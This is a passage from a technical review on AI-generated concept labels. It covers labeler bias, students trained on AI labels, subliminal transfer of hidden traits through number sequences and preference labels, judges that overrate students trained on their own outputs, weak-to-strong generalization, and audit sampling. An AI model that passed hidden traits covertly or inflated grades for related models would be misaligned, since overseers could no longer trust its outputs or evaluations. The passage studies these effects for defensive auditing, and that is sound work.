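(r + q)² = r² + q² + 2rq

If each bias lowers the estimate by 10 percentage points, the total bias is 20 points and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of their separate squares. If two biases of equal size point in opposite directions, they cancel out. Amin and colleagues argue that a person's social circle shapes both biases, so they tend to point the same way. In a language model, the first bias comes mainly from the texts it learned from and the second from later training and the prompt, so they may be less closely linked. The experiments measure only the total bias, so they support this explanation indirectly.

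For the average of k estimates, the expected squared error is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where μ is the total bias, V the variance of a single estimate and γ the correlation between the estimates' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The first two set a floor that more estimates from the same source can't lower, much as Kohli's panel could never be worth more than 2.6 votes.

In the main experiment, at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people rated the toxicity of 120 online comments. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of each group would find each comment toxic. For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models had a lower error than a single human estimate. The human estimators tended to guess too low and were less accurate about groups other than their own, especially when women estimated men's views.

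For women's views, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. An average of so few ratings can be imprecise. If half of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no ratings is typically off by 25 percentage points. Collecting more ratings would keep reducing that error, but asking the same model again would change little because its answers hardly vary.

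Letting the models reason often made them less accurate. In their written reasoning, they switched from predicting how a group would react to a comment to judging whether it met a definition of toxicity. Labels produced this way reflect the model's own rule instead of the group's concept.

The models' advantage also depends on the group. On a separate set of conversations with safety ratings, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose as the group became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. People were also clearly better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A model can therefore estimate the average reaction to a comment well and still miss the comments that one group finds harmless and another toxic.

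## What passes from the labeler to the trained model

A labeler can affect a student, or people's opinion of it, in three ways. Its wrong labels can teach the student a different concept. Its labels might also pass on traits unrelated to the concept. And if the labeler or a related AI grades the student, the grades may be too high. Only the first effect has direct evidence from models trained on concepts. The evidence for the other two comes almost entirely from other kinds of model.

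### Students that miss hateful comments

For *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 58,000 Bengali comments from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labeled a quarter of them for topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. Their instructions were to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" whenever a comment was unclear.

People also labeled 500 of the comments under the same rule. On average, the AI labelers missed about 80 percent of the comments that people found hateful and 75 percent of those they found sarcastic.

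| Labeler | Marked hateful | Marked sarcastic | Topic "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46 | 35 | 291 |
| Claude | 26 | 33 | 169 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 12 | 427 |
| Gemini | 11 | 2 | 390 |
| Grok | 10 | 7 | 441 |

Pramanik and colleagues blame the default rule, but they didn't test the labelers without it. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Claude chose "Other" less often than people did.

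They then trained more than 40 models on the AI labels, from decision trees to language models with billions of parameters. The best models matched held-out AI labels fairly well. BanglaBERT, a language model for Bengali, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no") of 0.77 on hatefulness and 0.59 on sarcasm. Against the human labels, the best models scored only 0.48 or 0.49 on both. A program that always answers "No" would score 0.48, so these models found almost none of the comments that people had marked as hateful or sarcastic.

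This fits the theory. As with Labeler C, a labeler that misses most cases can produce a student that misses all of them.

However, the gap between AI and human labels may not be the only cause. On the same 500 comments, the students also scored only 0.48 or 0.49 against Claude's labels for hatefulness, far below their scores in the main test. On topics, two of the three students fell from above 0.7 to 0.09, which is the score for always answering "Other". The study has no students trained on human labels for comparison.

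### Students that beat their labelers

AI labels can also produce good classifiers. Horych and colleagues (2025) had three language models label texts for media bias and took the majority vote, producing 48,330 labels. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on these labels performed about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, or better. They also beat the individual labelers by 5 to 9 percent on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely predictions track the reference labels. Horych and colleagues' stress tests of the classifier's behavior revealed weaknesses that the benchmark scores didn't show.

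The students may have averaged out their labelers' scattered mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from the vote, since the students learned from all three labelers but were compared with single ones.

The best evidence on CBMs is still the comparison by Debole and colleagues, in which models trained on LLaVA's labels learned much worse concepts than models trained on the reference labels. Unlike the media-bias classifiers, none of their student models clearly outperformed its labeler.

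### A preference hidden in numbers

Wrong labels are at least visible to anyone who checks them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described a way for traits to spread through data that look harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, lay out the usual experiment in four steps:

1. A system prompt tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
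2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student, which means they train an existing model further, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

How often the student says "cat" depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences. A student said "cat" 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, and 87 percent of the time when they trained only the smallest possible adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model.

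The effect is also fragile. One student model in Nief and colleagues' study named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given its training system prompt, but in only 13 percent with no system prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through the teacher's activations, the values it computes internally. The prompt about cats shifts these activations in a consistent direction, and this slightly changes the random numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write similar numbers acquires a similar shift, which also makes it favor cats if it is built on the same model as the teacher. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

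### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Let θ₀ be these shared weights and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights after it has acquired a trait, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε its small size. The teacher's outputs on any set of inputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

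δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction whenever any part of the teacher's change affects the outputs, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to Δ, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

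The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee later steps keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

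The student then recognized 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. Its training steps overlapped only slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the overlap was positive in 78 percent of the steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student copied the three outputs just as well.

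### Students with a different base model

Transfer is much weaker when the teacher and student come from different base models (the trained models that fine-tuning starts from). *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters in words and then wrote answers to ordinary instructions. After training on these answers, a student with the same base model, Qwen3.6-35B, improved at counting letters by about 17 percentage points. A student based on a Nemotron model scored 9.5 percent, while a control student scored 9.3 percent.

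The teacher and student don't strictly need to share a base model, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers generated by teachers and counted how many students preferred their teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
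|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer remains in every row, but it is usually small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

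Tang and colleagues found more transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for the next word. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the probabilities include those of the animal names, so the signal is partly visible. In a related test with two Pythia models, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left the animal names out of the loss.

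### When only labels or scores pass

A concept label is much shorter than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something as short as a choice between two answers can carry a trait. A student model with no special preference wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A judge built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled one sequence as better and one as worse. The judge chose based on how much more likely each sequence became when its prompt said that it loved cats.

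The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The first student's preference for the judge's animal was about 13 points higher than the second's for cats and lions, but only 1.4 points higher for pandas. Yes-or-no judgments can therefore pass a trait to a student. But the researchers had used the judge's internal probabilities to select labels for exactly the differences the prompt caused. When the judge gave its choice as text, as most AI labelers do, the effects were weak and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

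In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores without selecting for the trait. Students wrote invented syllables or numbers and learned to produce text the judge scored highly. The score was the judge's own probability of writing the same text. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference clearly moved toward the judge's preferred animal, but a typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by only about 7 percent. Few students changed the answers they gave. With larger judges or judges from another model family, the researchers could not establish transfer in any setting.

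Hidden traits can also pass between models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to prefer pictures of a certain animal. The teachers then saw pictures of geometric shapes and wrote eight two-digit numbers for each picture, in a range that depended on the number of shapes. In the largest effect, a student with the same base model, trained on these numbers, chose the panda out of six animals 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for a control student.

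The study also covered five features of faces, such as beards and headwear, which are much like the concepts in a CBM. The students' preferences for these rose by only 1.3 to 3.5 points, and most of the increases could be due to chance.

A teacher's trait can affect how a student represents images as well as which ones it prefers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more similar to their teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher's prompt said it hated the animal or color in question.

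### Whether concept labels can carry hidden traits

These experiments used numbers, ordinary answers and judges' scores, so they give only indirect evidence about concept labels. The amount of information in the labels doesn't rule out transfer. Eight numbers, each with 25 possible values, can hold about 37 bits. A bird photograph has 112 yes-or-no labels. If a fifth of these are "present", they could hold up to about 80 bits, though less in practice because many concepts occur together.

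Most concept labels have a right answer, which is a more important limit on what a labeler can pass on. Hatami and colleagues chose a task with many valid answers so that two teachers could both be right and still write different numbers. If two labelers label every bird correctly, their labels are identical, so no one can tell from the labels which labeler loves pandas. Hidden traits can affect concept labels only through mistakes and borderline cases. Free-form tags leave more room for hidden traits, because many different tags can suit the same text.

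In typical concept labeling, the labeler and the trained model also don't share a base model. De Santis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label images for a new layer on an ordinary image classifier, and Debole and colleagues used LLaVA's labels to train a ResNet-18. Steerling-8B learned from a Qwen-based annotator that had learned from Mistral's tags.

Some label-free CBMs share a network with their labeler, because they use CLIP's image network and learn from CLIP's scores. But CLIP is the unmodified starting model in this case, with no added trait, so Δ in the theorem is zero and there is no hidden change to transfer. If CLIP's image network can't distinguish two kinds of wing, the CBM has the same weakness whatever the labels are, because it uses that network.

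The condition could hold if a developer fine-tuned an open VLM to label concepts and then built the student from another copy of the same VLM. Even then, a CBM that only identifies birds has few outputs that could reveal an unrelated preference. A language model like Steerling-8B has many more, since it can write about anything.

### Judges that favor their own students

Kim and colleagues found that language models often overrate answers from other models made by the same company. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, showed that a model acting as a judge can also favor a student model trained on its outputs. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5's, then compared the two students' answers.

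In one test, the student trained on GPT-4o's answers won about 55 percent of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged them, but about 37 percent when Gemini did. The students and their answers were the same both times, so which student looked better depended on the judge.

Li and colleagues measure the bias by comparing the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from both judges. GPT-4o's student averages 46 percent, and GPT-4o's rating of it is about 20 percent higher than that average. Gemini's rating of its own student is about 17 percent higher than that student's average, and the mean of the two biases is about 18 percent.

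The judge's bias toward the trained model depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. When the two were the same model, the bias averaged about 24 percent over two benchmarks. When one had learned from the other's outputs, it was about 20 percent. When they only belonged to the same family, it was about 9 percent for models of the same series and 3 percent for different series. The bias was nearly absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it doesn't affect every pair of judges equally.

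The judges were poor at recognizing answers from their own student models, which suggests that they were responding to a familiar style or format rather than deliberately favoring related models. Yes-or-no concept labels have no style, so if a judge overrates labels from its own model family, it more likely does so because it makes the same mistakes as the labeler. Concept names and descriptions do have a style, so a judge could prefer the ones its own family wrote even if another model's were equally accurate.

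This bias matters most when a developer compares CBMs with different labelers. If GPT-4o labeled the data for one and Gemini for the other, a judge from either model family could favor the CBM trained on its own family's labels, and the ranking might change with the judge. The bias may matter less when a single judge compares two versions of a model trained on the same labels.

Mistral both produced the tags behind Steerling-8B's concepts and graded the results, so its grades could be biased toward its own work. This may be one reason it rated its own tags higher than the annotator's labels. Human raters scored the tags even higher than Mistral did, which is some evidence against a large bias in that part of the grading. But there are no human scores to compare with Mistral's for the annotator's labels or for the words that Steerling-8B's concepts promote.

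## Weak-to-strong experiments, where the student knows more than its labeler

A student that already understands hostility better than Labeler B does might not copy all of B's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this with language models from the GPT-4 family. They had a small model label the data, then trained a much larger one on those labels. The small model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but the experiment also shows how well a student can do with a less capable AI labeler. When the student outperforms such a labeler, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization.

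### How much of the gap a student recovers

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels for half of the data. This model then labels the other half.
2. They fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect labels.

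The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

If the labeler is right 70 percent of the time, the student 80 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its labeler scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

A student can have a good PGR and still copy a systematic error from its labeler. Suppose that 10 of the labeler's 30 points of error are random, 10 are on texts in one dialect, and 10 are on texts that even the ceiling model gets wrong. A student that fixes the random errors but copies every dialect error has a PGR of 0.5.

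Burns and colleagues found that the PGR differed greatly between three kinds of task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, it was above 0.2 even with very weak labelers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest labelers but could exceed 0.4 when the labeler was closer in size to the student. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, it was usually about 0.1.

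### Why a student can beat its labels

Burns and colleagues attribute these gains to what the large model learned before it saw any labels. If the model already represents the concept, the labels only have to indicate which of its many concepts the task is about, and labels with many mistakes can do that.

One of their tests supports this explanation. They trained a linear classifier, with true labels, on the large model's activations, and it was right 72 percent of the time. When they first fine-tuned the large model on the small model's faulty labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78 percent. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82 percent. So training on the faulty labels made the true concept easier to find in the large model's activations.

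The gains depend on limited training, since a student with unlimited data would match its labeler and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit the labeler's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires true labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar effect in a simple mathematical model, where too much training on the labeler's answers can make the student forget what it had learned beforehand.

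To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The student's target becomes

target = (1 − α) × label + α × student's own yes-or-no answer

where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the labeler gives "hostile" a probability of 0.2 but the student's own answer is "hostile", the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly hurt smaller students.

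The method would need changes for most concept labels. It sets the student's threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", which suits tasks where both answers are equally common. For a concept present in 2 percent of texts, it would wrongly count at least 48 of every 100 texts as containing the concept.

### Which errors the student copies

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by whether they assume a student that can represent more than its labeler, different regularization, or training that stops early. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact result for a simple student, a linear layer on top of a fixed network. The student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the labels, with unlimited labeled data and no regularization.

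Let f be the true concept and e the labeler's error, so the labels are f + e. Let Pf be the closest the student can get to f with a weighted sum of its network's features, and Pe the closest it can get to e. Training gives the student the output Pf + Pe. If ‖·‖² is the average square over all inputs, then

student's error = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

labeler's error = ‖e − Pe‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The student copies Pe, the part of the labeler's error that its features can represent, and filters out the rest. It is more accurate than the labeler if the squared size of the error it filters out is larger than ‖f − Pf‖², the squared size of the part of the true concept that it can't represent.

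In the earlier example of labelers A and B, suppose the student's features can represent "hostile" exactly, and A's random flips depend on details that the features don't capture.

| | Labeler's squared error | Part the student copies | Part it filters out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Labeler B, student can represent the dialect error | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Labeler B, student can't detect dialect | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.073 |

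In the last row, the student can't distinguish harmless texts in the dialect from other harmless texts, so it spreads B's false alarms over all of them, giving each a score of about 0.09. It sorts every text correctly. A richer network is therefore not always safer, because a clear feature for dialect lets the network copy B's mistake exactly.

The formula applies most directly to CBMs that add a linear layer to a frozen network, although they often use a different loss. Fine-tuning a whole network also changes its features.

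If the student can represent the true concept, its improvement over the labeler equals the average squared difference between its outputs and the labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a related result for a wider class of students. A developer could then estimate the improvement without true labels, but couldn't confirm from the labeler's labels that the student can represent the concept. Li and Cai give an example in which the same labels and the same student are compatible with two different true concepts. The student's error is 3 lower than the labeler's under one concept and 1 higher under the other.

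### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues also compared kinds of labeling error. In one test, the labeler and student were linear classifiers that classified answers to science questions using a network's internal numbers. The labeler could use only some of these numbers, while the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the labeler's mistakes. The student was hardly more accurate than the labeler. When the researchers instead trained it on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the labeler's error rate, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

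They then randomly flipped some of one such labeler's labels. The student recovered roughly the labeler's original accuracy. It had removed the added noise and kept the labeler's own mistakes, as the theory predicts.

Another experiment kept the error rate the same but put all the errors on the longest texts. The student fitted these errors much faster than those of a real small model. The most extreme experiment added the labeler's answer to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

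The main results may therefore be too optimistic for concept labels. Small language models seem to make mistakes that are hard for larger ones to predict, and the largest students copied the fewest of them. A labeler that marks harmless texts in one dialect as hostile follows a much simpler rule, closer to flipping the labels of the longest texts.

### Backgrounds, corrupted images and new data

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a concept and something that isn't part of it. In Waterbirds, an image collection, 95 percent of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. A labeler trained on these images may partly learn to recognize the background.

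Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student overcomes such an error. Their theory covers linear models with normally distributed features, both able to represent the true answer. Let ℓ, u and t be the shares of pattern-breaking examples in the labeler's training data, the student's training data and the test data. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the errors caused by the correlation are

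labeler: (t − ℓ)² × D

student: (u − ℓ)² × D

where D measures how clearly the labeler's features separate typical from untypical examples. Suppose ℓ is 0.4 and t is 0.5, so the labeler's error is 0.01 × D. A student whose data also have a share of 0.4 avoids this error entirely. If its share is 0.1, its error is 0.09 × D, nine times the labeler's. Both models also have errors from ordinary noise, which the student usually reduces, so it can still come out ahead if D is small.

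Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in four image collections. When the labeler had learned from skewed data, students with equally skewed data outperformed it on average. Making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain, although balanced data are a common remedy for spurious correlations. A plausible reason is that balancing adds more images that the labeler gets wrong, so the student sees the wrong rule more often. Retraining each student on the images it was most confident about, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

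Labelers also become less reliable on data unlike their own training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a labeler on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted versions, such as blurred or noisy ones. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its labeler. AIs that label concepts often face a similar shift, for example when a model trained mostly on web images labels skin lesions or the computer-generated rooms in Shapes3d.

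Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several labelers and adjusts each one's weight while the student learns. In most cases, the most accurate labeler ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN had no true labels to train on. But RAVEN starts with examples that all the labelers agree on, so if they share a mistake, as AI labelers often do, the student learns it from the beginning.

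### When the student and labeler make the same mistakes

A student can correct a label only if it would have judged the example differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how similar the two models' errors were before training. For yes-or-no answers without probabilities, their measure is

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

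where c is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and c₀ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time have a c₀ of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If c is 0.91, κ is 0.5.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students improved less when their errors were more like the labeler's (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between student and labeler. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

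They also looked at where the improvement came from. On questions that the labeler got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time, so it corrected most of the labeler's mistakes that it knew enough to correct. On questions that the labeler got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time, so it also learned things from the labeler that the ceiling model had not learned from true labels.

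Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this continues, a stronger student may correct fewer of its labeler's mistakes, despite knowing more, because it would share more of them.

### When the student overrules the labels

Newer methods let the student correct its labels more actively. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for such methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days.

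One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the labeler misses real cases and raises false alarms on each kind of example. It then weighs the label against the student's own view. Suppose the student thinks a text is 90 percent likely to be hostile, but the labeler marks it as harmless. If the labeler misses 40 percent of hostile texts like this one and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, the probability that the text is hostile is

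(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.79

so the student trains on a target of 0.79 instead of 0. This only works if the student's own view is informative. When Wen and colleagues tried the method at production scale with Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Another of the agents' methods, which relied heavily on the student's untrained answers, worked on mathematics but failed on computer code.

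The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which the system computed from true labels. A developer using this approach to find a method for a new concept would need reference labels for that concept.

A student that relies on its own knowledge may also settle on the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that get answers from a language model without any labels for the task. On comments from news sites, most methods picked out toxic comments even when the prompt asked about another feature, such as sexual explicitness. On political statements, they tended to sort by political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Faulty labels give a student more guidance than no labels, but if they fit two concepts about equally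 well, they may not determine which one the student learns.

The student lacks some concepts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without labels, a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The same problem arises when experts use a word in an unusual sense. If a website has its own definition of "hostile", a student trained to trust its own predictions may replace that definition with the everyday one, even where the labels were right.

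### What this means for concept models

The closest match to a CBM is an image experiment by Burns and colleagues. The labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a new linear layer on top of DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling model 74.9 percent, which gives a PGR of 0.42. A CBM built on a strong image network could improve on a weak labeler in the same way, as long as the network already represents the concept and the labeler's mistakes are hard to imitate.

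Many CBMs have the opposite arrangement, with a student smaller than its labeler. Debole and colleagues, for example, trained a small image network on labels from the much larger LLaVA. With the same network trained on reference labels as the ceiling, the concept scores give a PGR of roughly −0.14 on CelebA and −0.32 on Shapes3d, so there is no sign that the students corrected LLaVA's mistakes. A small student can still average out random mistakes, as the media-bias classifiers may have done, but it has less knowledge of its own to help it recognize systematic ones. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs reduced accuracy for minority groups.

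Steerling-8B combines both arrangements. An annotator much smaller than Mistral learned from Mistral's tags, and Steerling-8B, about 13 times the annotator's size, then learned from the annotator's labels. This second step resembles weak-to-strong training, but in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student models had finished learning from general text before they saw any labels, and they then trained on the labels only briefly. Steerling-8B learned its concepts throughout its main training run, so it had far more opportunity to fit the annotator's repeated mistakes.

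Even a student with a PGR of 1 on every listed concept would be limited to those concepts. In all of these experiments, the labels concerned the question the researchers wanted answered, so even wrong labels helped identify the task. But if sarcasm is missing from the vocabulary, no label covers it, even if the network represents it well. A developer who noticed the gap could probably add an output for sarcasm with a modest number of labels.

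## What an audit of the labeler would require

Even a capable student can copy its labeler's repeated mistakes, and good task accuracy doesn't rule them out. A developer who wants to know which concepts a student has learned therefore has to check the labels. A full audit would have seven steps:

| Step | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the labeler's version, prompts, thresholds and caps on the number of labels | Hints in the prompt, and "absent" labels for concepts the labeler never looked for |
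| 2. Have people label a random sample independently | False alarms, and totals that are too high or too low |
| 3. Search for missed labels | Concepts that the labeler tends to overlook |
| 4. Compute error rates for each concept and group | Systematic errors hidden by an average, such as false alarms on one dialect |
| 5. Relabel a sample with other prompts and unrelated models | Labels that depend on the wording or on one model's quirks |
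| 6. Review the concept vocabulary | Missing concepts, and different concepts merged under one name |
| 7. Grade the student with a judge unrelated to the labeler | Grades inflated by shared mistakes or a familiar style |

### Records, second opinions and the vocabulary

The record is easy to keep, but it has to be complete. A prompt that names a bird's species lets the labeler answer from general knowledge, as LLaVA could in the study by Debole and colleagues, and an auditor could not tell this from the labels alone. The developer should also record why a label is missing. The labeler may have checked for the concept and not found it, scored it just below the threshold, dropped it because the text already had the maximum number of labels, or never checked for it. An ordinary concept loss treats all four cases as "absent".

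Relabeling helps the auditor decide which texts humans should review, because texts on which two prompts or two models disagree are likely to be mislabeled. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 assign themes to quotes from conversations about health. Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.62 when compared with GPT-4's, but GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when compared with the majority choice of human annotators. An auditor who compared only the two models would have overestimated how well each matched the human labels.

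To find missing concepts, people can describe a random sample of texts in their own words before they see the vocabulary, then check whether the vocabulary covers what they noticed. A sample of 100 texts has a 95 percent chance of including a feature that occurs in 3 percent of texts, but only a 1 percent chance of including one that occurs in 1 of 10,000. Experts should therefore also list the rare concepts that matter for the model's purpose. To find merged concepts, people can sort texts that share a label into groups. If they keep separating mathematical functions from functions in computer code, the label covers two concepts.

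Another way to test the vocabulary of a CBM is to set every listed concept to its true value. If the model still gives wrong answers, the list may lack something the task requires, or the second stage may have learned its weights badly.

The judge in the last step should come from a different model family than the labeler and the model that named the concepts. It also needs to see the original texts or images, because a list of typical words can look right even when many labels are wrong. The auditor can test the judge by mixing in labels that people know to be wrong. If the judge approves 90 of 100 harmless dialect texts marked "hostile", its approval of the labeler's other "hostile" labels is weak evidence that they are correct.

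### How many labels people would have to check

Suppose an auditor wants to know a concept's precision to within d, with 95 percent confidence. If the true precision is p, the number of "present" labels that people have to check is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The auditor doesn't know p in advance, so the safe assumption is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For d = 0.1, n is 96 checks per concept. Steerling-8B has 33,732 labeled concepts, so checking all of them would take 3.2 million judgments. At a minute each, that is 54,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. Separate figures for five groups of texts would take five times as long. Guide Labs' human validation of Atlas covered 50 chunks for the tags and 50 for the derived concepts.

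Precision is easier to measure than recall, because the labeler has already picked out the texts to check. Measuring recall requires texts that contain the concept, including ones the labeler missed. If a concept is present in 1 of 10,000 chunks, people would have to read a million random chunks to find about 100 true cases. At a minute per chunk, this would take almost 17,000 hours per concept. Readers could look for several concepts at once, but not for all 33,732.

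Stratified sampling reduces the work by dividing the chunks of text into groups and sampling some groups more heavily than others. The labeler's own scores are convenient for forming the groups. Suppose 100 of a million chunks are about tax fraud. The labeler marks 100 chunks, 80 of them correctly, and so misses 20 true cases. If 15 of those 20 are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unmarked chunks, people can find 95 of the 100 true cases by reading those 1,000 chunks and the 100 marked ones.

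If people read 1,000 of the other 998,900 chunks at random and find no tax fraud, the true share could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that share, the labeler would have missed about 3,000 chunks, and its recall would be 3 percent instead of 80. To lower the limit to about ten missed chunks, people would have to read 300,000 and find no tax fraud. Stratifying by score is therefore a good way to find near misses, but not texts that the labeler doesn't associate with the concept at all. Keyword searches, user complaints and labels from an unrelated model can find some of these texts because they don't depend on the labeler's scores.

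Risk-based sampling concentrates the checks on concepts where errors would do the most harm. For Steerling-8B, an auditor might start with the 126 concepts for tone, demographic references and alignment that Guide Labs wrote itself. At 96 checks each, that would take about 12,100 judgments. Another 9,600 would cover 100 concepts chosen at random from the rest. The total is about 360 hours, which is realistic for a company. The random sample would show roughly what share of the other concepts are unreliable, but not which ones. Even if all 100 were reliable, up to 3 percent of the rest, or about 1,000 concepts, could be unreliable.

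Another option is to ask people about the labels with the least certain predictions, as VH-CBM does when it requests expert labels. This improves a model efficiently, but it can't replace the random sample because it misses errors in high-confidence predictions.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

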